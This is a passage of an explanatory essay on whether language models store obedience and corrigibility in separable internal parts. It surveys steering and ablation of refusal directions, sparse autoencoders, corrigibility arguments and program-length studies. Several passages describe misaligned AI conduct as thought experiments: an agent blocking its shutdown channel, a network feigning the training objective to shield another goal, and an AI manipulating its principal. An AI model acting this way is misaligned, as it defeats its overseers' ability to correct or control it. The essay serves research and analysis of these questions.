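# Whether neural networks store complex behavioural concepts such as obedience in modular form

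## What obedience, representation and modularity mean here

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, which training sets through repeated small corrections. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. Engineers choose how a network learns but don't write concepts into it by hand, so researchers have to look inside to find out what it has learned. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. Some researchers in this field study whether a network stores a given concept in one place or many, and whether that concept can be changed without changing others.

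Obedience is a hard case because it is both a behavioural concept, shown in what a system does, and a normative one, which depends on who has the right to tell whom to do what. One view is that a network stores such a concept in a separable part that someone could find and adjust. Another is that what looks like a single disposition is a collection of many specific skills and rules. A third is that the concept is so mixed with everything else in the network that nobody can change it alone. Few experiments address obedience under that name, so most of the evidence comes from studies of related behaviours: following instructions, refusing requests, displaying character traits, and choosing between conflicting instructions. Most of it also comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and examine.

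The answer matters because developers want to improve how well a model stays within its limits without damaging the rest of it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to the company's head of safety systems, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

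### The parts of obedience

Obedience means following an instruction because it came from a party with the authority to give it. For example, a bakery manager tells an assistant before going out, "Don't sell any more of the lemon cakes, they're for the wedding." A customer then asks for a lemon cake. The assistant obeys if they refuse the sale because the manager told them to.

The assistant first has to notice that the remark was an instruction. "The lemon cakes are going fast", said in the same tone, would have been chat, or at most a hint. He has to know that the manager decides what is for sale, however firmly a customer insists. He has to work out what the manager meant, including whether the ban covers slices and whether it lapses if the wedding party cancels. He has to notice conflicts and limits, because the owner, who outranks the manager, may have promised a neighbour a lemon cake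 that morning, and because no manager can authorise him to lie to a customer about whether a cake contains nuts. Then he has to decide to comply, which a resentful assistant might not do even if he understood all of this. Finally, he has to carry out the instruction, which means remembering it when the shop is busy and finding a civil way to say no.

These parts can fail separately. An assistant who forgets the instruction needs a different remedy from one who mistakes the customer for the owner's sister. The word "because" in the definition also matters. If the assistant never sells lemon cakes because he cannot reach the shelf, his conduct matches the instruction but he is not obeying it. We can distinguish obedience from a coincidental match by asking what he would have done if the manager had said the opposite.

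Researchers ask much the same question about language models. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) describes a test that gives a model the same input under two instructions, one asking for the task as normal and one setting a clearly defined alternative objective, and scores both responses against the original correct answer. A model that gives this answer under the alternative instruction has solved the task but ignored the instruction. A model can also follow an instruction but get the answer wrong. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) introduces a measure called instructional accuracy, which counts an answer as following the instruction if it is of the kind requested, even when it is wrong. By this measure, a model that wrongly answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia has followed the instruction. Most of the models in that work scored above 50 per cent on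 this measure for most tasks.

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, gave five models writing tasks with up to 20 constraints and found that compliance varied with the constraints' type, number and position in the prompt. They conclude that compliance "is not a monolithic capability". That seems right as a description of behaviour, but it doesn't show how a network stores the capability, since a single mechanism could also perform unevenly if some inputs are harder for it than others.

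Obedience, unlike instruction following, depends on who has authority and where that authority ends. An assistant who followed every instruction from anybody would obey people with no right to instruct it. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, that the safety of a model that follows every instruction depends entirely on who writes the instructions. Of the twelve models tested, over half complied in a way that also left them open to exploitation. Only two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, accepted correction without being exploitable. Twelve models and two probes make a small sample, but it is enough to show that the two properties can occur separately. Developers try to account for authority with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks some sources of instructions, such as the developer's system prompt, above others, such as the user. However, *Instruction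 Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites evidence that such rankings are unreliable.

Corrigibility, the readiness to be corrected, overruled or shut down by the people in charge, is distinct from obedience and applies even when nobody has given an instruction. A shop assistant who refuses on grounds of conscience to serve a customer, tells the manager, and steps aside when she takes over has disobeyed but is still corrigible. A software agent is not corrigible if, between orders, it blocks the channel through which a shutdown command would arrive, even if it has carried out every order to the letter so far. Some writers think corrigibility is simpler to specify than obedience or good values in general, but others dispute this. Experiments on refusals or instruction-following test only part of corrigibility.

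### Knowing what obedience is and being disposed to obey

A language model can know a lot about obedience without being obedient, just as a historian of monastic life may know more about obedience than any monk and still be disobedient herself. The way developers train these models makes this gap between knowledge and behaviour likely.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. To predict a soldier's letter or a novel about a mutiny well, it needs information about who commands whom and how people carry out or defy orders. Learning this does not make the network obedient. Given a question, a network fresh from pretraining may well continue with three more questions, because questions in its training text often come in lists. Post-training then uses example conversations and rewards for good answers to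 make the network behave more like an assistant. Much of what a model represents about obedience should therefore come from pretraining, and much of its disposition to obey from post-training. Whether that disposition uses the earlier knowledge is a separate empirical question.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. They add that a network's concepts need not match any human category. They call a network's internal representation of a concept a "feature". A feature's activity must predict that the concept is present, and changing that activity must change the behaviour associated with the concept.

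A probe addresses only the first condition. It is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the numbers inside the network, such as whether a message came from the manager or the customer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it when composing a reply, or may use it only when writing stories about managers. Testing the second condition requires intervention, which means changing the internal numbers and observing what the model does. Probing results are therefore mainly evidence of knowledge of obedience, while intervention results come closer to showing a disposition to obey.

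### Layers, heads and neurons

Nearly all the networks at issue are transformers, which handle text as a row of tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word. At each token the network keeps a running vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. This is the residual stream. The network consists of a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

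new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Each layer adds its output to the token's vector, so the vector at any depth equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers can therefore measure how much a single component contributed and subtract that contribution. Activations are the numbers the network computes at a layer for a given input. They change with each input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training.

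Attention heads move information between tokens. In the bakery conversation, a head might carry "the manager said this" from the noon remark to the point where the model composes its answer to the customer. The MLP, or feed-forward block, consists of neurons and works on one token at a time. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron as a pair of weight vectors, called the key and the value. The key determines which patterns in the residual stream activate the neuron. The neuron then adds the value to the stream, in proportion to how active it is.

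Some neurons come close to representing a single concept, but many respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer. Researchers call this polysemanticity. Its discovery led much of the field to study patterns across many neurons instead of single neurons.

### Directions, steering and removal

The simplest such pattern is a direction, a fixed vector in activation space along which a concept is supposed to vary. The usual way to find one is to subtract averages. Collect the activations h for prompts that call for the behaviour and for prompts that do not, average each set, and take the difference:

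r = mean of h with the behaviour − mean of h without it

Dividing r by its length gives a vector v of length 1. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) do this for refusal, a proxy that captures the decision not to comply. They use 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones. In Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, they read the activations at layer 20, just before the answer begins.

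Steering adds the direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Its size means little by itself. Joad and colleagues used 100 for Gemma and 2.5 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They searched for the smallest value that made the model refuse at least 90 per cent of the harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones below a chosen threshold.

Removal, also called directional ablation, takes the direction out by projection:

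h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h · v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and it measures how far the activation extends along v. The formula subtracts that component, so h′ · v is zero and everything perpendicular to v is unchanged.

Both operations can give misleading results. A difference of averages picks up everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. If the prompts that a model obeys also happen to be more courteous, r will be partly a courtesy direction. Joad and colleagues guard against one form of this by comparing most of their categories of refusal with the same pool of harmless prompts, so that differences between the resulting directions come from the prompts that call for refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that removing r by projection may not leave a meaningful activation, and that some models, such as Hermes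 Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense as a result. Such a failure doesn't prove that the concept was entangled with everything else, because zero may have been an unnatural value along r for that model.

A plain sum of concept vectors also cannot represent who does what to whom. If an activation were the sum of one vector for "manager", one for "assistant" and one for "order", the total would be the same whichever of the two gave the order. Zhang and McCoy (2026) make this objection with number sequences in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, noting that adding the vectors for 2, 1, 7 gives the same result as adding those for 2, 7, 1. They propose that networks bind each item to a role by multiplying a vector for the item with a vector for its position, and then add up the bound pairs. They tested this on three large language models, using simple sentences which stated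 that one worker would do something to another, with both workers drawn from 77 occupations. Their construction accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variance in each model's activations. The sentences contained no commands, but if commands work the same way, one direction could capture a general leaning towards compliance, while representing who may command whom would require binding each party to a role.

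### Four senses of "modular"

A network stores a concept in modular form if someone can identify the part that serves it and change that part with little effect on other functions. This is a stricter condition than localised storage, which means only that few units, layers or parameters are involved. The main switch of a house is localised but not modular, because it turns off the oven, the lights and the freezer together. Entangled storage is the opposite extreme from modular storage, in which changing one concept also changes others.

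"Part" can mean several things, and researchers who disagree about modularity are sometimes using different ones.

| Sense | What it requires of obedience | How one would check |
|---|---|---|
| By units | It has neurons or attention heads of its own | Switch those units off; obedience fails and other abilities survive |
| By direction | It has an axis, or a small set of axes, of its own once one rotates the coordinates | Compare its direction with the directions of other concepts |
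| By effect | Some intervention changes obedience and little else | Steer or remove, then measure many unrelated behaviours |
| By parameters | Training can change it through an identifiable set of weights that other behaviours do not need | Retrain only those weights, then test both obedience and the rest |

Success in one row does not guarantee success in the next. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven sets of prompts, covering refusals on safety grounds, for lack of information, for lack of ability and for no good reason. The cosine similarity of two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for different kinds of refusal are therefore at least partly distinct. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals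 of both harmful and harmless prompts.

The effect sense matters most in practice and is the hardest to establish, because "little else" depends on what the experimenter thought to measure. A model that passes tests of arithmetic and general knowledge after an intervention may still have become ruder or more credulous if nobody tested for those changes. Finding a mechanism also doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour. Barez and colleagues mention the hydra effect, in which other components make up for one that a researcher has disabled, and they warn that an intervention can work in one model or setting and fail in another. Such compensation could make a unit look unimportant to obedience even if it produced most of that behaviour in the intact network.

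### A two-neuron example

In a layer with only two neurons, every activation is a pair of numbers. Obedience could lie along (0.8, 0.6) and politeness along (−0.6, 0.8), and later layers could read each concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction.

Both neurons contribute to both concepts. A fully obedient activation is (0.8, 0.6), which gives an obedience reading of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and a politeness reading of −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Switching off the first neuron changes the activation to (0, 0.6), so the obedience reading falls to 0.36 and the politeness reading rises to 0.48. A researcher who studied the neurons one at a time would report that the two concepts were entangled.

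The two directions are still perpendicular. Adding one unit of obedience raises the first neuron by 0.8 and the second by 0.6 but does not change the politeness reading. Rotating the coordinate axes to line up with the two directions puts obedience on one axis and politeness on the other. In this example, obedience is modular by direction and by effect, but not by units.

Suppose instead that politeness lies along (0, 1) and the obedience direction is unchanged. The dot product of the two directions is now 0.6, so one unit of steering towards obedience also raises politeness by 0.6. Removing obedience affects politeness too. Projecting the obedience direction out of a purely polite activation, (0, 1), leaves (−0.48, 0.64), which lowers politeness from 1 to 0.64.

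Whether that spillover occurs depends on how later layers read the activation. Zhang and McCoy note that read-out vectors can recover each item in such a sum without interference if the items' vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. For politeness in the second version of the example, the read-out vector is (−0.75, 1). Its dot product with the politeness direction is 1, and with the obedience direction it is −0.6 + 0.6 = 0. If later layers read politeness in this way, steering towards obedience doesn't change the politeness value they read, even though the two directions overlap. The angle between two directions is therefore weak evidence about entanglement until someone has measured the model's behaviour.

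The same small network shows what the parameter sense adds. Suppose the network already raises obedience when the manager speaks, and is then trained to do the same for the owner. New weights of 0.8 and 0.6 from an "owner is speaking" signal to the two neurons would achieve this and, in the first version of the example, leave politeness unchanged even though both neurons are shared. But ordinary training might not find those weights. If it settled on 1 and 0.5, the obedience reading would rise by 1.1 and politeness would fall by 0.2 each time the owner spoke, and a test of obedience alone would not detect this error.

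Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and networks appear to represent more concepts than that. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Packing concepts in this way is called superposition. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it leads to interference between concepts and to neurons that respond to several of them. It also makes Zhang and McCoy's result less reassuring, because more than d vectors in d dimensions cannot all be linearly independent, so the network cannot have clean read-outs for every concept at once. It can still function if few concepts are active at a time.

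Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for undoing the packing. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. It first computes how strongly each entry is present, a = σ(hW + b), where σ is a simple non-linear function, and then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = aD + c, where the rows of D are the dictionary entries. Training makes the following quantity small:

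‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second term adds up the strengths of the entries in use, so training favours using few of them. The balance between the two terms is set by λ. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as there are numbers in the activation.

A sparse autoencoder might find a single feature for obedience that no individual neuron reveals, or forty features for forty kinds of instruction. Which result it gives is partly an artefact of the tool. Zhang and colleagues describe how broad, frequent features can dominate training and crowd out rarer, more specific ones. A feature for "an instruction from someone who has no right to give it" could be lost this way, absorbed into a general feature for "instruction". They also list features that never activate and reconstruction errors that accumulate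 as the model runs. Barez and colleagues add that many extracted features may have no causal role. A feature that activates whenever someone gives an order may therefore be part of the mechanism of obedience, but showing that it is requires an experiment in which changing the feature also changes the model's compliance.

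## How complex obedience is

How much information a network needs in order to obey affects where it could store that information. A few neurons or a single direction might hold obedience if it is a compact concept, although the network could still spread it across many places. A long list of separate rules would take more room and be harder to find and change as a unit.

The usual measure of complexity here is description length, the number of bits needed to specify something given what the reader already knows. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Prior knowledge can make a description much shorter. A bakery manager can tell an experienced assistant "the usual for Saturdays", while a newcomer would need a page of notes. "Obedience is simple" could therefore mean that a short text would define it for a reader who knew nothing else, or that a few words are enough for a reader who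 already understands people. The second claim is much weaker, and writers on the subject do not always say which they mean. Most of the theoretical arguments are about corrigibility and the measurements are about instruction following, so both bear on obedience only indirectly.

### The argument for a simple core

Many writers on AI safety think that human values are complex. *Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, states this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. On this view, any simple goal proposed as the whole of what an AI should want is almost certainly wrong. The article claims that AI preferences have no "simple and non-meta solution". The word "non-meta" leaves room for a goal that refers to people themselves, such as deferring to them, instead of listing what they value.

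Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, which other researchers attribute to Machine Intelligence Research Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests that corrigibility may be a goal of this kind. It describes an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it: unfinished, possibly mistaken in ways it cannot detect, and being repaired by someone outside. If that is the core of corrigibility, it does not depend on specifically human values. Aliens would want the same from an AI they built, and so would an AI that built another AI.

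The article also explains why a more obvious design fails, in which the agent is uncertain about its goal and is told that the answer depends on the programmers. A sufficiently advanced agent might take the programmers apart to learn everything about them, update its goal, and carry on without them. Similarly, a bakery assistant who learned the manager's preferences from her diary and then ignored her would know what she wanted without leaving her in charge. A corrigible agent has to let the programmers observe and correct it even when it thinks it already knows what they would say.

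The article claims only that its candidate principle is simpler than human values, and it advises against relying on the principle alone. An AI that seemed corrigible while it was weak might behave in unforeseen ways once it became more intelligent and reconsidered the principle. The article therefore also recommends specific safeguards, such as a reliable suspend button.

Christiano (2017) argued in *Corrigibility* that corrigible behaviour may be easy to learn even if nobody can write down a useful definition. An agent doesn't need an accurate model of someone's preferences to predict that they want it to stop when they press the off button, or that they dislike being lied to. He also argued that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing a plan that does.

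Christiano also argues that the target is large. An agent that knows only roughly what its overseer prefers can still work out that the overseer would want this rough understanding improved, so it helps improve it. Agents that start with many different errors would then move towards the same result, which he calls a broad basin of attraction. Training has to supply fewer bits of information to hit a larger target. For illustration, if one in a trillion possible dispositions were acceptable, singling one out would take about 40 bits, because 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion. If one in a thousand were close enough for later correction to fix the remaining errors, about 10 bits would be enough.

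He gave about a 50 per cent chance that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can articulate in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems. He also granted that learned corrigibility does not protect against failures in the learning itself. If the agent mispredicts what its overseer would object to, it may do something objectionable while still trying to be corrigible.

Harms (2024) argues in *0. CAST* that corrigibility is a single, fairly simple property that generates obedience, caution, transparency and willingness to shut down. In his example, a person tells an agent to draw pictures of cats. The agent's only goal is to keep this person, its principal, able to correct it, and cat pictures don't directly affect that. But the order is an attempt to change what the agent is doing, and a principal whose orders have no effect has lost one means of correction, so the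 agent draws the cats. On this account, a network needs no stored rule for each kind of order, because obedience follows from one goal and some ordinary reasoning.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) presents this as a way to build foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind products such as chatbots, and contrasts it with approaches that struggle to specify complex values. Nobody seems to have tested it. Introducing an interview with Harms, Robert Wiblin reports Harms's view that the theory has led to essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks or training runs. Harms has withdrawn part of the theory. In an edit to *0. CAST*, he wrote that his attempt at a mathematical measure had "failed catastrophically", and he later identified a flaw in the basin metaphor, though he thinks other parts of the work still have value.

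The failed formula is some evidence that corrigibility has no short definition that assumes no prior knowledge. It is weaker evidence about whether a network that already understands people could learn corrigibility with little extra training. Networks learn to recognise chairs, for example, even though nobody has a satisfactory formula for "chair".

### Whether obedience includes the complexity of human preferences

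One reader objected to Harms that if corrigibility includes obedience, it takes on all the complexity of human preferences. Following even a short order, such as the manager's ban on selling lemon cakes, requires knowing what the speaker meant, which depends on what they want. This worried the reader because, as Harms had argued, a learner with a complex target tends to learn proxies for it instead.

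Harms replied that obedience emerges from corrigibility and is not part of its definition. He compared it to building nanomachines, a goal too complex for training to reliably make it an AI's core drive. But he expects almost any superintelligent AI to want nanomachines as a means to other ends. An agent with a simple goal may likewise do many complicated things to achieve it.

If this reply is right, the complexity of interpreting orders lies in the agent's knowledge rather than its goal. That is plausible for language models, which learn a lot during pretraining about what people mean. But obedience would then depend on how well the agent reasons each time it receives an order. Nobody has shown that current models follow instructions for anything like this reason.

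The derivation also leaves out the limits of authority. Harms accepts that his corrigible agent, if its principal told it to build a biological weapon, would check repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences and then build it. He thinks such misuse is probably the greatest weakness of the approach. The bakery assistant, by contrast, should refuse to lie about nuts however often the manager confirms the order. Harms keeps his target simple by leaving most ethical judgement to the principal. Adding limits might take only a short list, or it might bring back much of the complexity he hoped to avoid.

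Another reader doubted that Harms's examples belonged to one concept, and preferred to think of corrigibility as a modification that designers could apply to many different goals, starting with something basic such as shutting down on command. Harms agreed that an AI trained on examples like his would first memorise particular responses and then pursue an assortment of aims. These would combine into a single aim only with luck, and he regards making that happen as the main purpose of careful refinement after the initial training. So even if corrigibility can be defined in one sentence, a network trained on examples of it could learn forty separate habits that approximate the definition.

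### Concepts that are short to describe but hard to learn

Yudkowsky thinks that corrigibility probably has a core with lower algorithmic complexity than all of human value, but he expects supervised learning on human-labelled examples to have great difficulty finding that core. In his view, almost any detailed way of thinking about how to achieve things leads towards not deferring, so deference conflicts with the rest of an agent's cognition in a way that a simple goal would not. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but did not produce humans who defer to natural selection.

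A rule can be short to describe but hard to learn. In a standard example from learning theory, someone secretly chooses about half of a row of 100 lights and labels each pattern of lights "odd" or "even", depending on how many of the chosen lights are on. Specifying the secret set takes at most 100 bits. But when the lights go on and off at random, no group of lights predicts the label unless it includes every chosen light. A learner that improves through small corrections therefore gets almost no sign that it is getting closer. Yudkowsky's worry about deference has a different cause, but it also concerns how hard a solution is to find rather than the solution's length.

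The behaviour of present models doesn't settle this disagreement. They can learn to follow many instructions with modest training, as Christiano's view would predict, but Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems that can think through the consequences of their own goals and would benefit from resisting correction.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what form corrigibility would take inside an agent, which is more directly relevant to how a network would store it. Yudkowsky worries that a more intelligent agent would reconsider the central principle and reach unexpected conclusions. Christiano expects corrigibility to influence how the agent reasons, rather than to be an explicit principle it consults. An explicit principle could have an identifiable location in the network, but a general influence on reasoning might not, even if it could be described briefly.

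### The pointer argument

A network may be able to acquire a complex goal while storing little new information, by referring to something it already knows. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways a network that learns to pursue objectives of its own could acquire the intended objective. Training could write the objective directly into the network's goals, or the network could first learn about the objective as part of its knowledge of the world, so that training would only have to make its goals refer to that knowledge. The second route avoids storing the same information twice. A language model already learns about people in pretraining, so its goals could include a reference to "what they want" instead of a long account of what people want.

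Hubinger and colleagues also describe the possibility that a network that understood the training objective might pursue it only because doing well in training would protect some other goal from modification. A network that pursued the objective for its own sake would have the same knowledge, so we can't tell the two apart by finding that knowledge in a network.

Referring to a stored concept could take very little information. Suppose a network stores a million concepts, each with its own number. Specifying one takes log₂(1,000,000) bits, or about 20, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. With a billion concepts, it would take about 30 bits. If "do what the party with authority says, within the limits of that authority" is one of the stored concepts, post-training might only have to connect it to the model's behaviour.

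If a pretrained network doesn't already store obedience as a concept, training has to assemble it from concepts the network does store. A definition that combined six of them would take 120 bits to name them and more to say how they fit together. If a soldier's obedience, a nurse's obedience and a shop assistant's obedience were separate concepts with little in common, the definition would grow longer with every new setting. The dispute about how simple obedience is therefore depends largely on whether the network already stores obedience, or at least a concept close to it.

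Even if a network does store obedience in modular form, training has to select that concept from among similar ones. A network that models people probably distinguishes what a person said, what they meant, what would please them, and what they would want after more thought. In most conversations, acting on any of these leads to the same reply, and a training example helps to choose between two of them only if they lead to different replies. If the speaker in every training conversation is also the person in charge, even a million examples supply no information about whether to obey the person in charge or whoever is speaking. The 20 bits are the information needed to specify the right concept once somebody has found it, and ordinary training data may not contain all 20.

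Similar concepts can lead to very different behaviour in a capable agent. Harms argued that an AI that aimed to adopt its principal's desires might kill everyone, as long as it kept a record of the principal's brain to learn from later. An AI that aimed to help its principal get what they want might manipulate the principal into wanting something easy to supply. Both goals have short descriptions, but neither leaves the principal in charge. These are thought experiments about very powerful systems, but they show why referring to what people want is not enough to specify obedience.

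### Measuring the shortest program

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much information a behaviour requires by estimating the length of the shortest program that adapts a pretrained model to a task. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a language model learns nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining, and that post-training only brings it to the surface. The paper studied mathematics, translation and instruction following, which this section uses as a proxy for obedience.

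They define a task T as a collection of possible inputs, with a probability for each, and a rule for scoring the answers. The complexity of the task at a performance level δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches that level:

C(T, δ) = min { length of P : average score of P ≥ δ }

A program that solved school mathematics problems from nothing would have to be very long, since it would need to understand English as well as arithmetic. Their main quantity is therefore the conditional complexity, in which the program may use a model whose weights are θ:

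C(T, δ | θ) = min { length of P : average score of P using θ ≥ δ }

This corresponds to the weaker meaning of "simple", in which a short description is enough for a reader who already knows a lot. The difference between the two quantities is the amount of information the model contains about the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not estimate that difference, because finding the shortest program without a model is too hard.

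No general procedure can find the shortest program with a model either. They instead wrote many working programs, measured their length and performance, and kept those that no other program beat on both counts. The length of any working program is an upper limit on the task's complexity, because a shorter one may exist. They used three strategies:

- A prompt program places a few worked examples, and sometimes an explanation of the task, before each question.
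- A data program contains training examples, trains the model on them and then answers the questions.
- An adapter program contains a small set of additional weights, which it attaches to the model.

The first two strategies compress their text using the model's predictions. A token with probability p under the model takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so more predictable text takes fewer bits. For example, a token with a probability of one half takes one bit, while one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The total length includes the Python script and any stored data or weights, but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program.

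A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, less than a typical paragraph of text) brought the pretrained model Olmo3-32B to 72.2 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The best scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, required programs of slightly more than 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes.

The GSM8K figure is the length of a program that reaches a good score, while the IFEval figure is the length at which scores stop improving. On almost any task, the last few points add far more length than the first. The two figures therefore don't show that following instructions is more than two thousand times as complex as school mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also give figures that allow fairer comparisons, some from a separate experiment on how training changes program length.

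| Pretrained model | Test | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 5 million | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 25 million | 68.5%, its best |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 50 billion | 58.4%, its best |

For Olmo3-7B, reaching the best IFEval score took five times as many bits as reaching the best GSM8K score. For SmolLM3, a smaller model, reaching the best GSM8K score took far more bits than instruction following did for any model. Neither task therefore consistently took more bits than the other in these results.

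The length of the smallest program, 4,358 bits, suggests that it was a prompt program. The scripts for these programs take up 3,704 bits by themselves. If so, the compressed text that turned a poor mathematics model into a good one would be only 654 bits, or about 82 bytes. That is closer to the scale of the pointer argument, and it suggests that the model could already do most of the mathematics and needed to be told what kind of answer to give.

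The IFEval figure, however, doesn't rule out that a 20-bit reference could be enough. The longest programs in the study stored adapter weights, which is an inefficient way to specify a behaviour if the model already contains the right concept. For comparison, a steering direction would take 65,536 bits in a model whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. The study didn't test steering, so it doesn't show whether one direction could have matched the longer programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to find shorter programs by combining the data and adapter strategies and failed, but they say this may be due to the particular method they used.

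When the measurements were repeated on post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement on either test. Post-training had made it possible to obtain the behaviour with a short program, but only after developers had put a large amount of information into the weights. Olmo3's post-training used about 180 gigabytes of data, and the post-training of both models included data for IFEval and GSM8K. The result fits the view that post-training makes existing knowledge easier to reach, but it could also partly reflect practice on the same kinds of question.

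A short program doesn't show that the behaviour is modular, because even an 82-byte prompt can change what happens in every layer of the network. Vergara-Browne and colleagues originally hoped to use sparse autoencoders to track how features inside the models change during adaptation. They gave this up because sparse autoencoders trained on the same version of a model produced vastly different features.

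### Learning to follow instructions without being taught

If pretrained networks already contain something like instruction following, training that doesn't teach it directly should still bring it out. Instruction tuning, the usual way to teach it, trains a model on pairs of instructions and good responses. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained pretrained models on the responses alone. Afterwards the models followed instructions, though not quite as well as models trained on the full pairs.

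Hewitt and colleagues also trained models on instructions from a single narrow field. A model trained only to write poems on request would afterwards write a recipe when asked for one, in the usual format rather than in verse. They call both effects implicit instruction tuning.

Their third experiment involved no training. They wrote a tiny language model by hand, with three rules, and multiplied its probabilities with those of a pretrained model:

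probability of next token ∝ pretrained probability × rule-based probability

A pretrained model followed instructions when it was combined with three rules. The first gradually made it more likely that the response would end, the second made repetition less likely, and the third raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts, whatever the context. None of the rules referred to what the instruction asked for, so whatever connects instructions to suitable responses must have come from the pretrained model.

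This result supports the pointer argument for instruction following, and researchers have found that some character traits are also present before post-training. The result is weaker evidence about obedience, because a model could produce answers that match instructions without representing anyone's authority or giving an instruction more weight than other text. A model trained to predict text learns that a clear request in a document is often followed by a good answer. The hand-written rules may only have kept it from rambling, repeating itself or drifting into another kind of document.

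*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) raised a related doubt earlier about what instruction tuning teaches. Kung and Peng trained T5, an older Google language model, with deliberately damaged instructions. In some cases they cut the task description down to the permitted answers, such as "positive" and "negative". In others they gave examples with the wrong answers. These models performed about as well as models trained on the original material.

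They then compared instruction-tuned models with random guessing on classification tasks with little training data. The tuned models gave exactly the right answer 43 per cent of the time, compared with 42.6 per cent for choosing at random from the permitted answers and 30 per cent for the untuned model. Almost all of the apparent improvement could therefore have come from learning which answers were allowed.

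Kung and Peng's result applies most clearly to tests with a short list of possible answers, where knowing the list helps a lot. Random guessing could not produce a usable recipe, so their result doesn't explain what Hewitt and colleagues found. T5 is also much weaker than current models, which can follow long and unusual instructions. Still, both studies show that a higher score after instruction tuning doesn't prove that training has added a concept of instructions. The model may already have had the ability, or it may have learned only the format of the answers.

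### What a measurement of obedience would need

IFEval gives a model an ordinary task, such as explaining a concept, along with rules that a computer can check, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding commas. Automatic checking makes the scores reliable, but some outputs pass by accident, because a network that hardly understands the question can still avoid commas. In the program-length study, a version of Olmo3-7B with random weights instead of pretrained ones scored 26.6 per cent on IFEval after adaptation and 1.1 per cent on GSM8K.

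The test also covers only some parts of obedience. It measures whether a model carries out a clear instruction, and to some extent whether it understands one. All the instructions come from the same unnamed user, so the model never has to work out who is entitled to give them or where that person's authority ends.

A better measurement would apply the program-length method to scenes in which authority makes a difference. Each scene would have several versions. The person in charge gives an instruction in one version and the opposite instruction in another. In others, someone without authority says the same words, or the person in charge asks for something they have no right to order. The model would score a point only if it responded correctly to every version, which would rule out most coincidental matches. Researchers would run the test on a pretrained model, before developers had trained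 it to be an assistant.

The number of bits would mean little without a control, such as the same scenes with an invented rule like following whoever is wearing green. If the model needed far fewer bits to follow legitimate authority than to follow people in green, this would suggest that it already had a usable concept of authority. If both took about the same number, training would probably be building each rule from simpler parts.

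Researchers could then measure how program length grows as they add settings. If a program developed on scenes in shops also worked in hospitals, on ships and in software companies with almost no additions, that would favour a single concept which the program refers to. If each new setting required another few thousand bits, obedience would look more like a collection of separate rules, which would fit evidence that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of instruction.

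Finding a short program that passed in new settings would be strong evidence that obedience is simple for a network that already understands people. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence that obedience is complex, because the method gives only an upper limit on complexity, and there might be a shorter program that nobody had thought to try.

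## The view that obedience is held in a separable part

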